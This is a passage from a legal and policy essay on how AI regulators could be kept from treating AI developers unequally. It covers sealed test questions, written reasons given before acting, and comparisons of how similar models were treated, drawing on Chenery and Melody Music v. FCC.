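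However, the bill also tells the official to consider how a change would affect companies subject to some of its main provisions. There are only a few such companies, so an official could defend a favor to B by saying that he had properly considered the burden on B. Congress could limit this by requiring the official to consider costs for companies of a given size rather than for any particular firm.

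Publishing the tests reduces safety, because developers can train a model to pass them and attackers can learn what officials fear. The regulator could instead publish only the pass mark and the general subjects, and give a court a sealed copy of the questions before testing began. A judge could then check that officials had not written new questions after seeing A's results. Officials could still choose subjects in which they expected A to do badly, so outside experts should help choose the subjects.

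### Written reasons

The Iran notices show that a duty to give reasons can become a routine of copying old sentences. Reasons are more useful when officials must write them before acting. In a 1999 review of psychological experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully if they know beforehand that they will have to justify a choice to someone whose views they do not know. People who learn this afterward tend to defend what they have already done. The Pentagon wrote its supporting memo on Anthropic three days after the announcement, too late for writing it to make the decision more careful.

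Having reasons stated early also helps in court. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), judges have normally assessed an agency's decision by the grounds the agency gave at the time. If officials said that A's model failed a weapons test, they could not easily defend the order later by citing A's customer contracts. Officials might respond by listing every possible reason in advance or by putting the important ones in a classified appendix.

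Officials could write a page of reasons without delaying an emergency order by more than an hour or two. Publishing the full reasons could help an attacker exploit a flaw before A fixed it, so officials could publish a summary and give the full version to A and a judge. The summary would have to name the test or rule involved, because other companies couldn't learn from "national security" alone how to avoid the same order.

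### Explaining why similar models were treated differently

A regulator could also have to explain why it acted against A's model and not B's. There is a precedent in broadcasting. In the 1960s, the FCC refused to renew the license of a Florida radio station whose owners had taken part in rigged television quiz shows, although it had renewed the licenses of NBC, which broadcast such shows. In *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back for the agency to identify the differences between the two companies and explain why they mattered under the law.

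For AI, the regulator could attach a comparison to every withdrawal order, listing the other models with similar test results, what officials did about each one and why. This would give A the comparison that courts often demand, which A usually can't make itself because B's reports are confidential.

Officials could avoid the comparison by never testing B, or by calling the two models different because of some trivial feature. The law should require the same tests for all covered models and define similarity by the test results. Officials could also take a token step against B, such as sending a warning letter, so the comparison should include how severe each response was.

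If officials had to test five models before acting against one, a dangerous model might stay available for weeks. The law could instead let an order take effect at once and give officials 14 days to compare the model with the others. Even then, some officials might not act against one model because they did not want to explain their treatment of another, and the public would remain exposed to both.
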